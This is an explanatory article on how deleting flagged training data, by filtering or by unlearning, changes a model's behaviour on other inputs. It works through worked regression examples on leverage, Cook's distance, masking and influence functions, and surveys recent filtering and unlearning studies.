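# Side effects of deleting flagged training data on a model's behaviour elsewhere

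## What does it mean to delete flagged data, and what counts as a side effect?

Machine-learning models learn from examples. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn from text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. All the examples adjust the same parameters, so a text about tulips changes numbers that the model also uses for roses, and possibly for tax law. Removing that text from the training data can therefore change the model's answers on subjects the text doesn't mention.

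*Flagged data* are training examples that a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts texts or images into categories) or a person's request has marked for removal. Developers routinely remove such examples, usually because they are personal, copyrighted or harmful. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) touches on all three reasons. The company filters its data to reduce personal information. It designed its web crawler to obey websites' opt-out signals, and it consults a US government list of notorious piracy sites when deciding which sites to exclude. It lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching as measures against illegal content. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's notes on GPT-5.6, an earlier model, also mention safety classifiers that limit harmful or sensitive content in training.

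According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such summaries should help rightsholders judge what kinds of content developers used and how far they met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. OpenAI's summary gives no figure for how much data any of these steps removed. Developers' published descriptions of their models often omit the amount of data filtered, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on a model's capabilities in another.

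### Filtering, unlearning and the retrained reference

*Filtering* removes flagged data before training. *Unlearning* changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the flagged data. The standard for judging unlearning is the *retrained reference*, the model the developer would get by training again from scratch without that data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, put this formally. Call the full training data D, and call the examples to delete F, the *forget set*. Whatever remains of D is the *retain set*. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance, or the random starting values), so training on the retain set yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow that same distribution. It is approximate, within a tolerance τ, if the distance between the two distributions is at most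 τ, and researchers can measure the distance in various ways. A popular choice borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how little a result may depend on any one person's data. For any set S of possible outcomes it demands that

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped, where small values of ε and δ mean that the models are hard to tell apart.

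Many methods called unlearning never attempt this, Yoon and colleagues argue. Some train the model to refuse questions, and others scramble its internal representation of a topic. Both do well on common tests, which check only whether the model has stopped giving the right answer. A model that refuses every question would score very well on such a test. A model retrained without the data might score rather badly, since a model that never read a particular biography can still get some answers partly right from general knowledge.

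Developers settle for approximate unlearning because retraining takes so much computing time. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) needed about 1,560 seconds to retrain a small image classifier, while two of the unlearning methods they tested took 30 seconds and 2 seconds. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models.

In work on dangerous capabilities, the forget set is often a whole subject, and researchers have to decide what that subject includes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted language models that were ignorant of medicine but still competent in biology. They counted virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. By that definition, worse answers about viral disease are an intended effect of the filter, while worse answers about infant sleep are a side effect.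 Other targets are even harder to define. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which might cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

### What a filter takes by mistake

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, and 100 of them explain how to make poisons. A filter flags every document that scores above a high threshold. It flags 60 documents, 54 of which are poison recipes. Its *precision*, the share of flagged documents that are poison recipes, is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Its *recall*, the share of all the poison recipes that it flags, is 54 out of 100, or 54%. To catch more of the recipes, the developer lowers the threshold. The filter now flags 500 documents, including 98 of the recipes, so recall rises to 98%. Precision falls below 20% because the other 402 documents are harmless, such as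 toxicology lectures, crime novels and the safety label on a box of rat bait.

The recipes that the cautious filter missed were the ones that looked most like ordinary text, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags harmless documents that resemble them. The looser filter wrongly flags only 4% of the 9,900 harmless documents, but that is about 400 documents, four times the number of recipes.

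Researchers who filter for safety have mostly accepted this tradeoff. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately over-filtered to miss as little as possible. They wanted to remove text that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, and their simplest filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It had a recall of 98% on both of their test sets, with a precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other, which included more ordinary web text. The terms include "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so the filter probably also removed harmless documents about biology and medicine. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a shorter final stage it flagged 9.36%, but nearly half of those were restored after a trained classifier checked them, even though the classifier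 was strict enough to flag a document if any passage scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise favoured recall over precision in its keyword filter for writing about AI, which flagged 9.30% of the main training data.

Deleting a correctly flagged document can also delete unrelated text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical by their finer labelling. About 77% of all the documents in their collection contained some medical tokens, so filtering whole documents removes too much non-medical text and still leaves a lot of medical text behind. They therefore argued for filtering individual tokens. This worked better, though the more aggressive settings still hurt performance on the subjects they wanted to keep.

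They tracked that harm through the model's loss on medical, biological and other academic texts. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. *Perplexity*, which is often reported instead, is e raised to that average. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

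*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a step that trains the model against the target subject. If the classifier flags a harmless document by mistake, that document drops out of ordinary training, and the model may also be trained against it.

### A difference between two models

A *side effect* is a change in behaviour on inputs outside the forget set. Some papers call it collateral damage or collateral forgetting. To speak of a change one needs two models to compare, and the choice of the pair decides what the number means. For any *group*, a subset of inputs that share a trait such as a class, a dialect or a subject, the arithmetic is

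unlearned − original = (retrained − original) + (unlearned − retrained),

where each word stands for that model's accuracy on the group. The gap between the retrained reference and the original model is the effect of the data. The gap between the unlearned model and the retrained reference is the damage done by the method.

Suppose a developer deletes everything about tulips from a model's training data. The original model answered 80% of questions about roses correctly, a model retrained without the tulip texts gets 77%, and the unlearned model gets 70%. Seven of the ten lost points come from the unlearning method. The other three would have been lost even with perfect unlearning, because the model had learned something about roses from the tulip texts. Anyone who compares only the original and unlearned models will wrongly attribute all ten points to the loss of those texts.

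Dolgova and Stich use "collateral forgetting" only for losses that retraining without the flagged data would have avoided. That is the right measure of a deletion method, but it is too narrow for the model's users, who are also affected by the losses that retraining would have caused. Both kinds of loss therefore count as side effects, as long as they are distinguished.

With filtering, there is no second gap. The filtered model was trained from scratch without the flagged data, so it is its own retrained reference. Any loss relative to an unfiltered model, including loss from removing wrongly flagged data, is therefore an effect of the missing data.

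An unlearned model can do better than the reference, which is also a problem. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes. One simple method, which just continued training on the remaining pictures, left the model 9 points above the retrained reference on new couch pictures and almost 32 points above it on the deleted ones. The deleted pictures evidently still had much of their influence on the model.

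The retrained reference is sometimes the wrong target. Developers who delete data for privacy often try to match it, but *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) points to other settings in which developers want the lowest possible performance on the forget set. They may want the model to perform below the reference on poisons, but comparing the two on roses still shows how much this has harmed performance there. The same paper divides the retain set into examples that are correlated with the forget set, and so more sensitive to forgetting, and remote ones. Roses are presumably close to tulips and tax law is remote, but leverage and influence, two measures of an example's effect on a model, give a firmer basis for that judgement.

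### Lost information, shifted proportions, damage by the method

Side effects have three causes, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest side effect is *lost information*. Deleting a flagged document also removes any useful material in it, which the model may not be able to learn elsewhere. Similarly, if a baking school throws out a handbook because one chapter explains how to distil spirits at home, it can end up with worse bread the next year because the handbook also had its only good account of yeast.

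*Shifted proportions* can do harm even when the remaining data still covers what was deleted. For example, a shop assistant might use records of past sales to guess what fit a customer wants. Some customers ask the shop to erase their records, and most of them happen to buy loose trousers. Hundreds of loose-trouser sales remain on file, which is enough to learn from. But when a customer gives no hint, the assistant now offers a slim pair, because slim pairs make up more of the records.

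*Damage by the method* comes from the act of erasing. A pianist unlearns a piece by practising it wrongly until she can no longer play it, and afterwards she stumbles in other pieces that use the same fingering. The retrained reference is like a pianist who never learned the piece and plays the others without trouble.

Only the pianist's trouble shows up as a difference between the unlearned model and the reference. Lost information and shifted proportions are both effects of the data. To tell them apart, the developer needs a further experiment that removes the flagged texts and restores the balance with other texts of the same kind. O'Brien and colleagues did something close to this in the final stage of training for one of their models. They replaced the removed documents with ones that had matched the keyword list but passed the classifier, so the share of scientific text stayed about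 the same. *Alignment Pretraining* filled its gaps with random draws from the remaining data. That keeps the total amount of text constant, but because 9.30% was removed, every other kind of text grows by about a tenth on average.

### Why averages hide the matter

The score of a group that makes up 1% of a test can fall by 20 percentage points while the average falls by only 0.2, because the average weights each group's loss by its size. A developer will normally ignore a drop that small in the average.

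This happened in the couch experiment. One method Dolgova and Stich tried, influence unlearning, estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted examples and shifts them accordingly. It ranked second of seven on their overall score for closeness to retraining. Its accuracy on the whole test was 71.5%, against 72.1% for the retrained reference, but on couches it was 32.0% against 49.6%. Couches are one class in a hundred, so this 17.6-point shortfall added less than 0.2 points to the gap in average accuracy.

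Small groups are harder to assess individually because the retrained reference model's accuracy varies by chance from run to run. Over five runs, its accuracy on couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, compared with 0.2 for the test as a whole. A gap of 17.6 points is well outside that variation, but a gap of five points in a single run could easily be due to chance. Telling a real effect from chance requires statistical power, which is usually low for small groups.

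## How can one calculate which predictions move when examples are removed?

Comparing two trained models can show that a group's accuracy has changed, but not why, and the comparison is noisy for small groups. For least-squares regression, a simple kind of model, a formula can take the model fitted to all the data and calculate exactly what retraining without the deleted examples would produce, with no refitting. Any change in the predictions is therefore an effect of removing the data, not of errors in the deletion method. Statisticians worked out much of this in the 1970s to find records on which a study's conclusions depended too heavily.

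Suppose someone wants to estimate fruit prices from six receipts. Three are for one apple each, at 1 euro. The fourth is for three apples and comes to 6 euros, perhaps from a more expensive stall. The last two are for one pear each, at 2 euros. Each receipt is a training example with two *features* (the number of apples and the number of pears) and a recorded value (the total). The regression assumes one price for all apples and one for all pears. It chooses these two numbers, its *coefficients*, to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded totals.

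Every pear receipt implies a price of 2 euros, so that is the estimate for pears. Three of the apple receipts imply a price of 1 euro and the fourth implies 2, so least squares gives a weighted average, with weights proportional to the square of the number of apples. The three small receipts have weight 1 each and the large one has weight 9, so the estimated price of an apple is (3 × 1 + 9 × 2) / 12, or 1.75 euros.

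### Leverage and residuals

The same calculation works for any number of features. Put the features in a table X, with one row per example and one column per feature, and put the recorded values in a column y. The least-squares coefficients are

b = (X'X)⁻¹X'y,

where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse. The predictions for the training examples are then Hy, where

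H = X(X'X)⁻¹X'.

H is called the *hat matrix* because it turns y into the predictions, which statisticians write as ŷ (y with a hat). In *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (1978), Hoaglin and Welsch credit the name to the statistician John Tukey.

The entry h_ij, in row i and column j, is the amount by which prediction i rises when recorded value j rises by 1. For example, if the fourth receipt had come to 7 euros instead of 6, the predicted total for one apple would be 25 cents higher. The diagonal entry h_ii, or h_i for short, is the *leverage* of example i, which measures how strongly the example's recorded value affects its own prediction.

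Leverage depends only on the features. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all n examples add up to p, the number of features, so the average is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch recommend looking more closely at any example whose leverage is more than twice the average.

The *residual* e_i is the recorded value minus the prediction. The six receipts come out as follows.

| Receipts | Apples, pears | Recorded total | Predicted total | Leverage | Residual | Change in apple price if one such receipt goes |
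|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.75 | 0.083 | −0.75 | +0.07 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 5 and 6 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fourth receipt has leverage above 0.67, which is twice the average. All four apple receipts have residuals of the same size, but deleting the fourth moves the apple price eleven times as far as deleting one of the others.

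The fourth receipt's residual is also deceptively small, because the receipt pulled the fit towards itself. Without it, the fitted price would be 1 euro per apple, and the model would predict 3 euros for three apples, missing the recorded total by 3 euros instead of 0.75. One can calculate this error without refitting by dividing the residual by 1 − h_i, which gives 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

### The formula for deleting a set

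Let S be the set of examples to remove, and let d_S be the list of errors that a model fitted without S makes on S. Now imagine keeping those examples but replacing their recorded values with that model's own predictions. They would lie exactly on its fit, so refitting to everything would return the same coefficients as leaving them out. Deleting S is therefore equivalent to lowering its recorded values by d_S. Because the coefficients respond to the recorded values in a linear way,

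change in b = −(X'X)⁻¹ X_S' d_S,

where X_S contains the rows of X that belong to S.

That still leaves d_S to find. The predictions on S change by −H_SS d_S, where H_SS is the block of the hat matrix whose rows and columns both belong to S. The errors on S after deletion are the old residuals e_S plus whatever the predictions have lost, so d_S = e_S + H_SS d_S. Solving for d_S gives d_S = (I − H_SS)⁻¹ e_S, where I is the identity matrix, and so

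change in b = −(X'X)⁻¹ X_S' (I − H_SS)⁻¹ e_S.

The prediction at a *query* q, which is any possible input to the model, changes by q' times this. When only one example is removed, the matrix I − H_SS is the number 1 − h_i, and the result matches the single-deletion formula in Hoaglin and Welsch.

For the fourth receipt, (X'X)⁻¹X_S' is 3/12 for apples and 0 for pears. Multiplying 3/12 by the error of 3 gives 0.75, so the apple price falls from 1.75 to 1.00 euros and the pear price stays at 2. The predicted total for two apples, the query (2, 0), falls by 1.50, from 3.50 to 2.00. The predicted total for an apple and a pear, the query (1, 1), falls by 0.75, from 3.75 to 3.00. Predicted totals for pears alone don't change.

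### When a query does not move

The change in the prediction for a query is the product of q'(X'X)⁻¹X_S', which measures how strongly the query is connected to the removed examples, and d_S, the errors that a model fitted to the remaining data would make on those examples. The prediction stays the same if either factor is zero, or if nonzero contributions from different removed examples cancel.

Pears have no connection to the fourth receipt because no receipt lists both kinds of fruit. But a prediction can change even when the query shares no features with the removed examples. Suppose the data instead consists of three receipts, with one apple for 1 euro, one apple for 2 euros, and an apple with a pear for 4 euros. Least squares puts the apple at 1.50 and the pear at 2.50. Without the receipt for the 2-euro apple, the apple falls to 1.00 and the pear rises to 3.00. The deleted receipt didn't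 list a pear, but the only receipt that did also listed an apple, so the model has to subtract the apple's estimated price to get the pear's.

The inverse (X'X)⁻¹ accounts for such indirect connections. Gradient-ascent unlearning adjusts a trained model to increase its error on the forget set. It lacks this correction, so a single step on the deleted receipt would leave the pear at 2.50.

Removing examples also has no side effects if the rest of the data already predicts them. If the fourth receipt had come to 3 euros, the apple price would be 1 euro with or without it, and no prediction would change, including the one for the receipt itself. A developer who deletes only examples like this avoids side effects, but the model still predicts what was deleted.

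Even then, the deletion makes the estimate less certain. If prices vary a little from receipt to receipt, the variance of the estimated apple price is proportional to 1/12 with the fourth receipt and 1/3 without it, so the standard error doubles. Hoaglin and Welsch warn that the more extreme examples generally carry the most information about certain coefficients, and that leaving one out can make those coefficients much less precise. This is lost information in the sense introduced earlier, and comparing predictions before and after the deletion will not reveal it when the remaining data happen to give the same answer.

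### How far the effect reaches

A large effect needs an example that the rest of the data would predict badly and that also has enough leverage to matter. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the two in a measure that statisticians now call *Cook's distance*:

D_i = (1/p) · t_i² · h_i / (1 − h_i).

Here t_i is the residual divided by its standard error. An example with leverage 0.9 and t = 1 has about the same distance as one with leverage 0.25 and t = 5.2, but only the second would stand out on a plot of the residuals.

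The fourth receipt has t = 2 and D = 6, while each of the small apple receipts has D = 0.05. Cook interpreted D by comparing how far a deletion moves the coefficients with their statistical uncertainty. Here, D = 6 means that deleting the fourth receipt moves the prices to the edge of the 94% confidence region around the old ones. He suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, deleting any one example should leave the coefficients well inside the 10% region.

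One of Cook's examples uses employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, and 1962 had the highest leverage, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most.

Cook also gave a limit on the effect of a single deletion. When the shift in each prediction is divided by that prediction's standard error, no query shifts more than the deleted example itself. Deleting the fourth receipt shifts the prediction by 3.5 standard errors for either three or two apples, 1.3 for an apple and a pear, and 0 for a pear. So calculating the shift for the deleted example is enough to limit the shift for every possible query, and if the first is small, the others are too. The limit applies only to shifts measured in standard errors. In euros, the predicted total for twenty apples falls by 15, far more than the 2.25 for the deleted receipt.

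Hoaglin and Welsch predicted the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity (density relative to water) and moisture content. Beam 4 had the highest leverage of the ten, 0.604, because it was light and dry while most of the lighter beams were fairly moist, though neither value was extreme on its own. Its residual was only −0.167, on strengths from about 11 to 13, yet deleting it moved each coefficient by about one standard error. Beam 6 had a residual nearly three times as large but a leverage of only 0.148, and deleting it moved each coefficient by less than half a standard error.

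The hat matrix they printed also shows how predictions for the other beams change. Deleting beam 4 raises the predicted strength of beam 9 by about 0.12, lowers beam 1's by about the same amount, and changes beam 8's by only 0.01. The changes to beams 1 and 9 almost cancel, so averaging them would hide both.

### When only the removed data determined the answer

The formula contains the inverse of I − H_SS, which doesn't always exist. The two pear receipts each have leverage 0.5 and a residual of 0, so deleting just one changes nothing, and the other still determines the price of a pear. If both are deleted, all four entries of H_SS are 0.5, so the determinant of I − H_SS is 0.5² − 0.5² = 0 and the inverse doesn't exist. The remaining receipts fit equally well with a pear at 2 euros, 50 euros or −3 euros. Two apples still come to 3.50, but a query that includes a pear no longer has a determined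 answer.

Deleting a single example can remove all the evidence about some combination of features if that example's leverage is 1. The model fits such an example's recorded value exactly, so the residual is zero even if the value is a typing error. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, describe this case as a parameter dedicated to one data point. They also prove that deleting an example multiplies the determinant of X'X by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the example's leverage. A determinant of zero means that the remaining data contain no evidence about some combination of features, and a determinant close to zero means that they contain very little.

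Deleting examples can leave a regression coefficient undetermined when the data include categories. Analysts often give each country, year or product its own column, with a 1 for examples in that category and a 0 for the rest. If nothing else in the model describes a category with m examples, each of them has leverage 1/m, and deleting all m leaves the category's coefficient undetermined. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) studied how deletions affect a regression about whether dictatorships report economic growth less accurately than democracies. More than 200 of its 209 features were category columns. They had to design a separate algorithm for such data because deletions can leave coefficients undetermined in this way.

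Software still returns a pear price, but the number now depends on the fitting procedure instead of data about pears. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty for large coefficients, which Welsch and Kuh treat as a set of extra made-up examples that pull every coefficient towards zero. With a small penalty of 0.1, the estimated pear price starts at 1.90 euros and falls to 0 when both receipts are deleted. A procedure that starts from arbitrary coefficients and improves them step by step would leave the pear price at its starting value, because no remaining receipt includes pears.

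### Masking

Single deletions can mislead even in less drastic cases. If we add an exact copy of the fourth receipt to the original six, two receipts list three apples for 6 euros, and the apple price rises to 39/21, or 1.857 euros. Deleting one copy changes the price by −0.107, back to 1.75, but deleting both changes it by −0.857, to 1.00, which is four times the sum of the two single effects.

This is *masking*, where several similar examples each look unimportant alone, but removing them together changes the result greatly. The two large receipts together have 18/21 of the weight in the apple price. Deleting one leaves the other with 9/12, which shifts the proportions between the cheap stall and the expensive one but barely moves the price. Deleting both removes all the information about the expensive stall, so the price then depends only on the small receipts.

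The block formula gets this right because H_SS includes the entries that link the removed examples to each other. Each copy has a leverage of 3/7 and a residual of 3/7, and the entry that links them is also 3/7. Treated alone, a copy has its residual divided by 1 − 3/7, which gives an error of 0.75. Treated together, the copies have

(I − H_SS)⁻¹ = [4 3; 3 4],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying by the residuals gives an error of 3 for each copy. That is the true size of the miss, since a model fitted to the small receipts alone predicts 3 euros for three apples.

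The usual warning signs are absent when each copy is checked alone. Its leverage is now 0.43, below the cutoff of 0.57 (twice the average), and its Cook's distance is 0.23, compared with 15 for the pair. Welsch and Kuh point out that groups of high-leverage examples can go unnoticed when analysts look at one row at a time. They discuss deleting the worst example, recalculating everything and repeating, but caution that this doesn't fully solve the problem. It works here because deleting one copy raises the other's leverage to 0.75. They also found it useful to look for pairs of examples with strongly correlated residuals. The correlation for the two copies is −0.75.

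Newer methods have the same problem. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of estimating the effect of deleting a group, including influence functions, which it uses as a first-order estimate of each example's effect. Methods that add up the effects of single examples failed even in regressions with one feature and a constant. They failed, for example, when a small clump of points lay far from the rest of the data, much like the two large receipts.

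Testing deletions one at a time can also overstate the effect of making them together. Suppose the seventh receipt is for three apples that the seller gave away, so its total is 0 euros. The apple price is then 21/21, or 1.00. Deleting the 6-euro receipt lowers it to 0.25, and deleting the receipt for the free apples raises it to 1.75, but deleting both leaves it at 1.00.

Finding the most influential set of examples is hard because there are so many possible sets to search. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) reversed one study's result by deleting under 6% of its data, whereas an earlier search had required deleting 19%. A developer with flagged data has an easier task, because the set is already known and the block formula applies to it directly. But a rule or classifier usually flags examples because they resemble each other, and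 similar examples can mask each other's influence. If a thousand texts all give the same facts about tulips, deleting any one of them will probably change nothing, and a developer who tests them one at a time will learn very little about the effect of deleting them all.

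## Do these calculations hold for large groups of examples and for neural networks?

The deletion formula is exact for least squares because the coefficients depend linearly on the recorded values. This isn't true of neural networks or of logistic regression, which estimates probabilities such as the chance that an email is spam. For these models, researchers estimate the effect of a deletion with an *influence function*, which measures what happens when an example counts very slightly less in training and extrapolates to removing it altogether.

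*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces influence functions to the statisticians Louis Jaeckel and Frank Hampel in the early 1970s, shortly before Cook published Cook's distance. Koh and Liang (2017) helped bring influence functions into machine learning with a faster way to compute them.

### From a slightly smaller weight to a deletion

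Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the total loss. Let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss, which lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would reduce the total loss.

Now reduce the weight of example i by a small amount ε. The gradients add up to −εg_i instead of zero, so the lowest point has moved. How far depends on how sharply the total loss curves. The *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives, records how the summed gradient changes as the parameters move. Call it C, since H already stands for the hat matrix. To bring the sum back to zero, the parameters must shift by an amount Δ for which CΔ = εg_i, so

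Δ = ε C⁻¹ g_i.

A full deletion means ε = 1, and the influence function simply puts 1 into a formula that is accurate only for small ε. If v is the gradient of the model's output at the query, then

estimated change at the query = v' C⁻¹ g_i.

For a group of examples, the estimate is the sum over its members.

In least squares, v is the query q itself, C is X'X, and g_i is −x_i e_i, where x_i is the example's feature vector and e_i is its residual. The estimated change in the coefficients is −(X'X)⁻¹X_S' e_S, and the exact change is −(X'X)⁻¹X_S' (I − H_SS)⁻¹ e_S. The estimate leaves out (I − H_SS)⁻¹, which converts the original residuals on S into the errors a model fitted without S would make there.

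Deleting the receipt for three apples lowers the apple price by 0.75 euros, but the estimate is only 0.19. The influence function doesn't account for the receipt's pull on the fit weakening as its weight goes down.

The gap between the estimate and the true change is wider when the deleted examples are similar. If m identical examples each have leverage h, the true change from deleting them all is the estimate divided by 1 − mh. The two copies of the large receipt had leverage 3/7 each, so the estimate for deleting both is too small by a factor of 7. Koh and colleagues derived a very similar formula for a family of classifiers that includes logistic regression.

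### Putting the missing factor back

A *Newton step* uses the same gradients but takes the Hessian of the remaining examples. This gives the exact answer in least squares. In other models the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the answer is approximate, but it is usually a good approximation. However, each new set of deletions requires inverting a new Hessian.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a compromise that takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In logistic regression, each step is the example's influence divided by 1 − h_i, where h_i is a suitably adapted leverage. They tested this on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, either at random or in clusters of similar examples. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects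 in essentially every case, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them.

The receipts show what the compromise still misses.

| Deleted receipts | Influence function | Rescaled influence function | Newton step (exact here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small apple receipt, of six receipts | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| The large receipt, of six | −0.19 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Both copies of the large receipt, of seven | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.86 |

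Rescaling corrects each example's own factor but not the links between examples. The theorem behind the method assumes these links are weak, which is common in data with many features but not among near-copies.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of removed examples. The term is positive when the two examples would shift the query's loss in similar ways. On six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks, the resulting estimates ranked the effects of group deletions much better than plain influence functions. But the new term comes from the curvature of the quantity being predicted, such as the loss on a test example. The predicted price of one apple has no such curvature, so the term would be zero and the estimate for the two copies would still be −0.12.

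For random deletions, the error depends on how many examples go and how many features the model has. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analysed logistic regression with n examples, d normally distributed features and k deletions, where k and d are well below √n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the Newton step's average error is kd/n², and the influence function differs from the Newton step by

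(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n².

Deleting the examples shifts the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n. Dividing the influence function's error by this shift gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n. The relative error grows as the developer deletes more examples (k) and as the model gains features (d), the latter even if only one example is deleted.

### Deleting up to a quarter of the data

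A filter deletes examples that have something in common, which should be the hardest case for an influence function. Koh and colleagues focused on this case, training logistic regressions on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples. The datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature value, formed a cluster, or came from a single class. Others contained the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on a test example, and some were random. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones.

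The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a group was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means that the predictions put the groups in exactly the right order. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less reliable. Absolute and relative errors could be large, and the predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example.

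To explain this, Koh and colleagues split the error into the part that a Newton step would fix and the part it wouldn't. On most of their data the Newton step was very close to the truth, so nearly all the error came from using the old Hessian. That explains the underestimates, but not why the order was so accurate. They constructed artificial data on which the influence function and the Newton step disagreed even about the direction of the change. They also showed that the order can fail when every group consists of copies of a single example, because the missing factor differs between groups and is largest where few similar examples remain after the deletion. They did not explain why real datasets behave so much better than the theory guarantees.

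They also studied naturally occurring groups. In the chemical and disease data, automatic rules had labelled the texts, and each rule gave only positive or only negative labels. Removing everything that a widely applicable rule had labelled changed the balance of the classes, so the model improved on one class and got worse on the other. Influence functions ranked the rules' effects on overall test loss perfectly. In a second dataset, paid workers had written sentences in several genres, and the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's sentences had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. Workers whose sentences helped the model in some genres made it worse in others.

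### The smallest deletion that reverses a result

Economists have used influence functions to estimate how few deleted records would reverse a study's conclusion. A limit on the damage from deleting the worst possible set of records would also apply to a developer's flagged set, which is unlikely to be the worst.

Huang and colleagues calculate that checking every set of 16 households in a study of 16,500 would take over 10⁴⁶ years at one second per set. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) instead compute each record's influence on the coefficient of interest, pick the records with the largest values and add those values up. In a well-known trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households), they found that removing 15 of the more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

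The shortcut can miss such sets. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points along a line with slope −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which brings the fitted slope to nearly +1. The shortcut selected a different point to delete, because the distant one has a leverage near 1 and so almost no residual. It also failed on real data about gene activity in mice. Deleting 172 of the 65,539 records reverses the sign of a coefficient, but the shortcut failed to reverse it even when allowed to delete 656.

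A greedy search, which repeatedly deletes the most influential record and refits the model, passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests, but it can miss the most influential set. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point isn't in the most influential set of three. The greedy search deletes that point first and never restores it, so it can't find the right set.

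Their own method finds the best set exactly when only one coefficient matters. With a single feature x, deleting S lowers the coefficient by

(sum of x_i e_i over S) / (sum of x_i² over the examples that remain).

For the two copies of the large receipt, this is (18/7) / 3, or 0.857, as before. A set can therefore have a large effect because its members push the coefficient strongly in one direction, or because little evidence remains without them. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible change, scores each example by x_i e_i + ηx_i², and selects the k examples with the highest scores. It uses the change from deleting those k examples as the next guess, and stops when the set no longer changes. If the regression has other features, the method first subtracts what they explain and then holds those adjustments fixed.

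In their audit of economic regressions, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved lower limits on how many records must be deleted to reverse a result. In the study of dictatorships' growth figures, deleting 2.8% of the records reverses the conclusion, and they proved that deleting 0.7% or less cannot. For one regression about cash transfers, the proven minimum equalled the number known to be enough, 5 of 4,543 records. For others, the two numbers differed by about a factor of three.

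Some set of records is always the most influential, so even a large maximum influence may be ordinary. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) presents a test for whether a set's influence is excessive. The test sets the suspicious records aside, divides the rest into blocks and finds the maximum influence in each block. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and calculates how likely the observed influence would be by chance. When the data have heavy tails, even a small set can have an enormous influence by chance, so the test requires stronger evidence to classify it as excessive.

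### Why neural networks are harder

The derivation assumed that training ends at a lowest point of the loss, where the gradients cancel, and that a small change in the data moves that point only a little. But a neural network's loss usually has many low points, and retraining may end at a different one. Developers also often stop training before the gradients cancel, and the Hessian may have no useful inverse there. The Hessian is also very large. For a language model with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards, it would have about 16 quadrillion entries.

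Two networks trained on the same data give different answers if they use different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the seed can also change how much influence an example has. A calculation based on the data alone cannot predict these effects of the seed.

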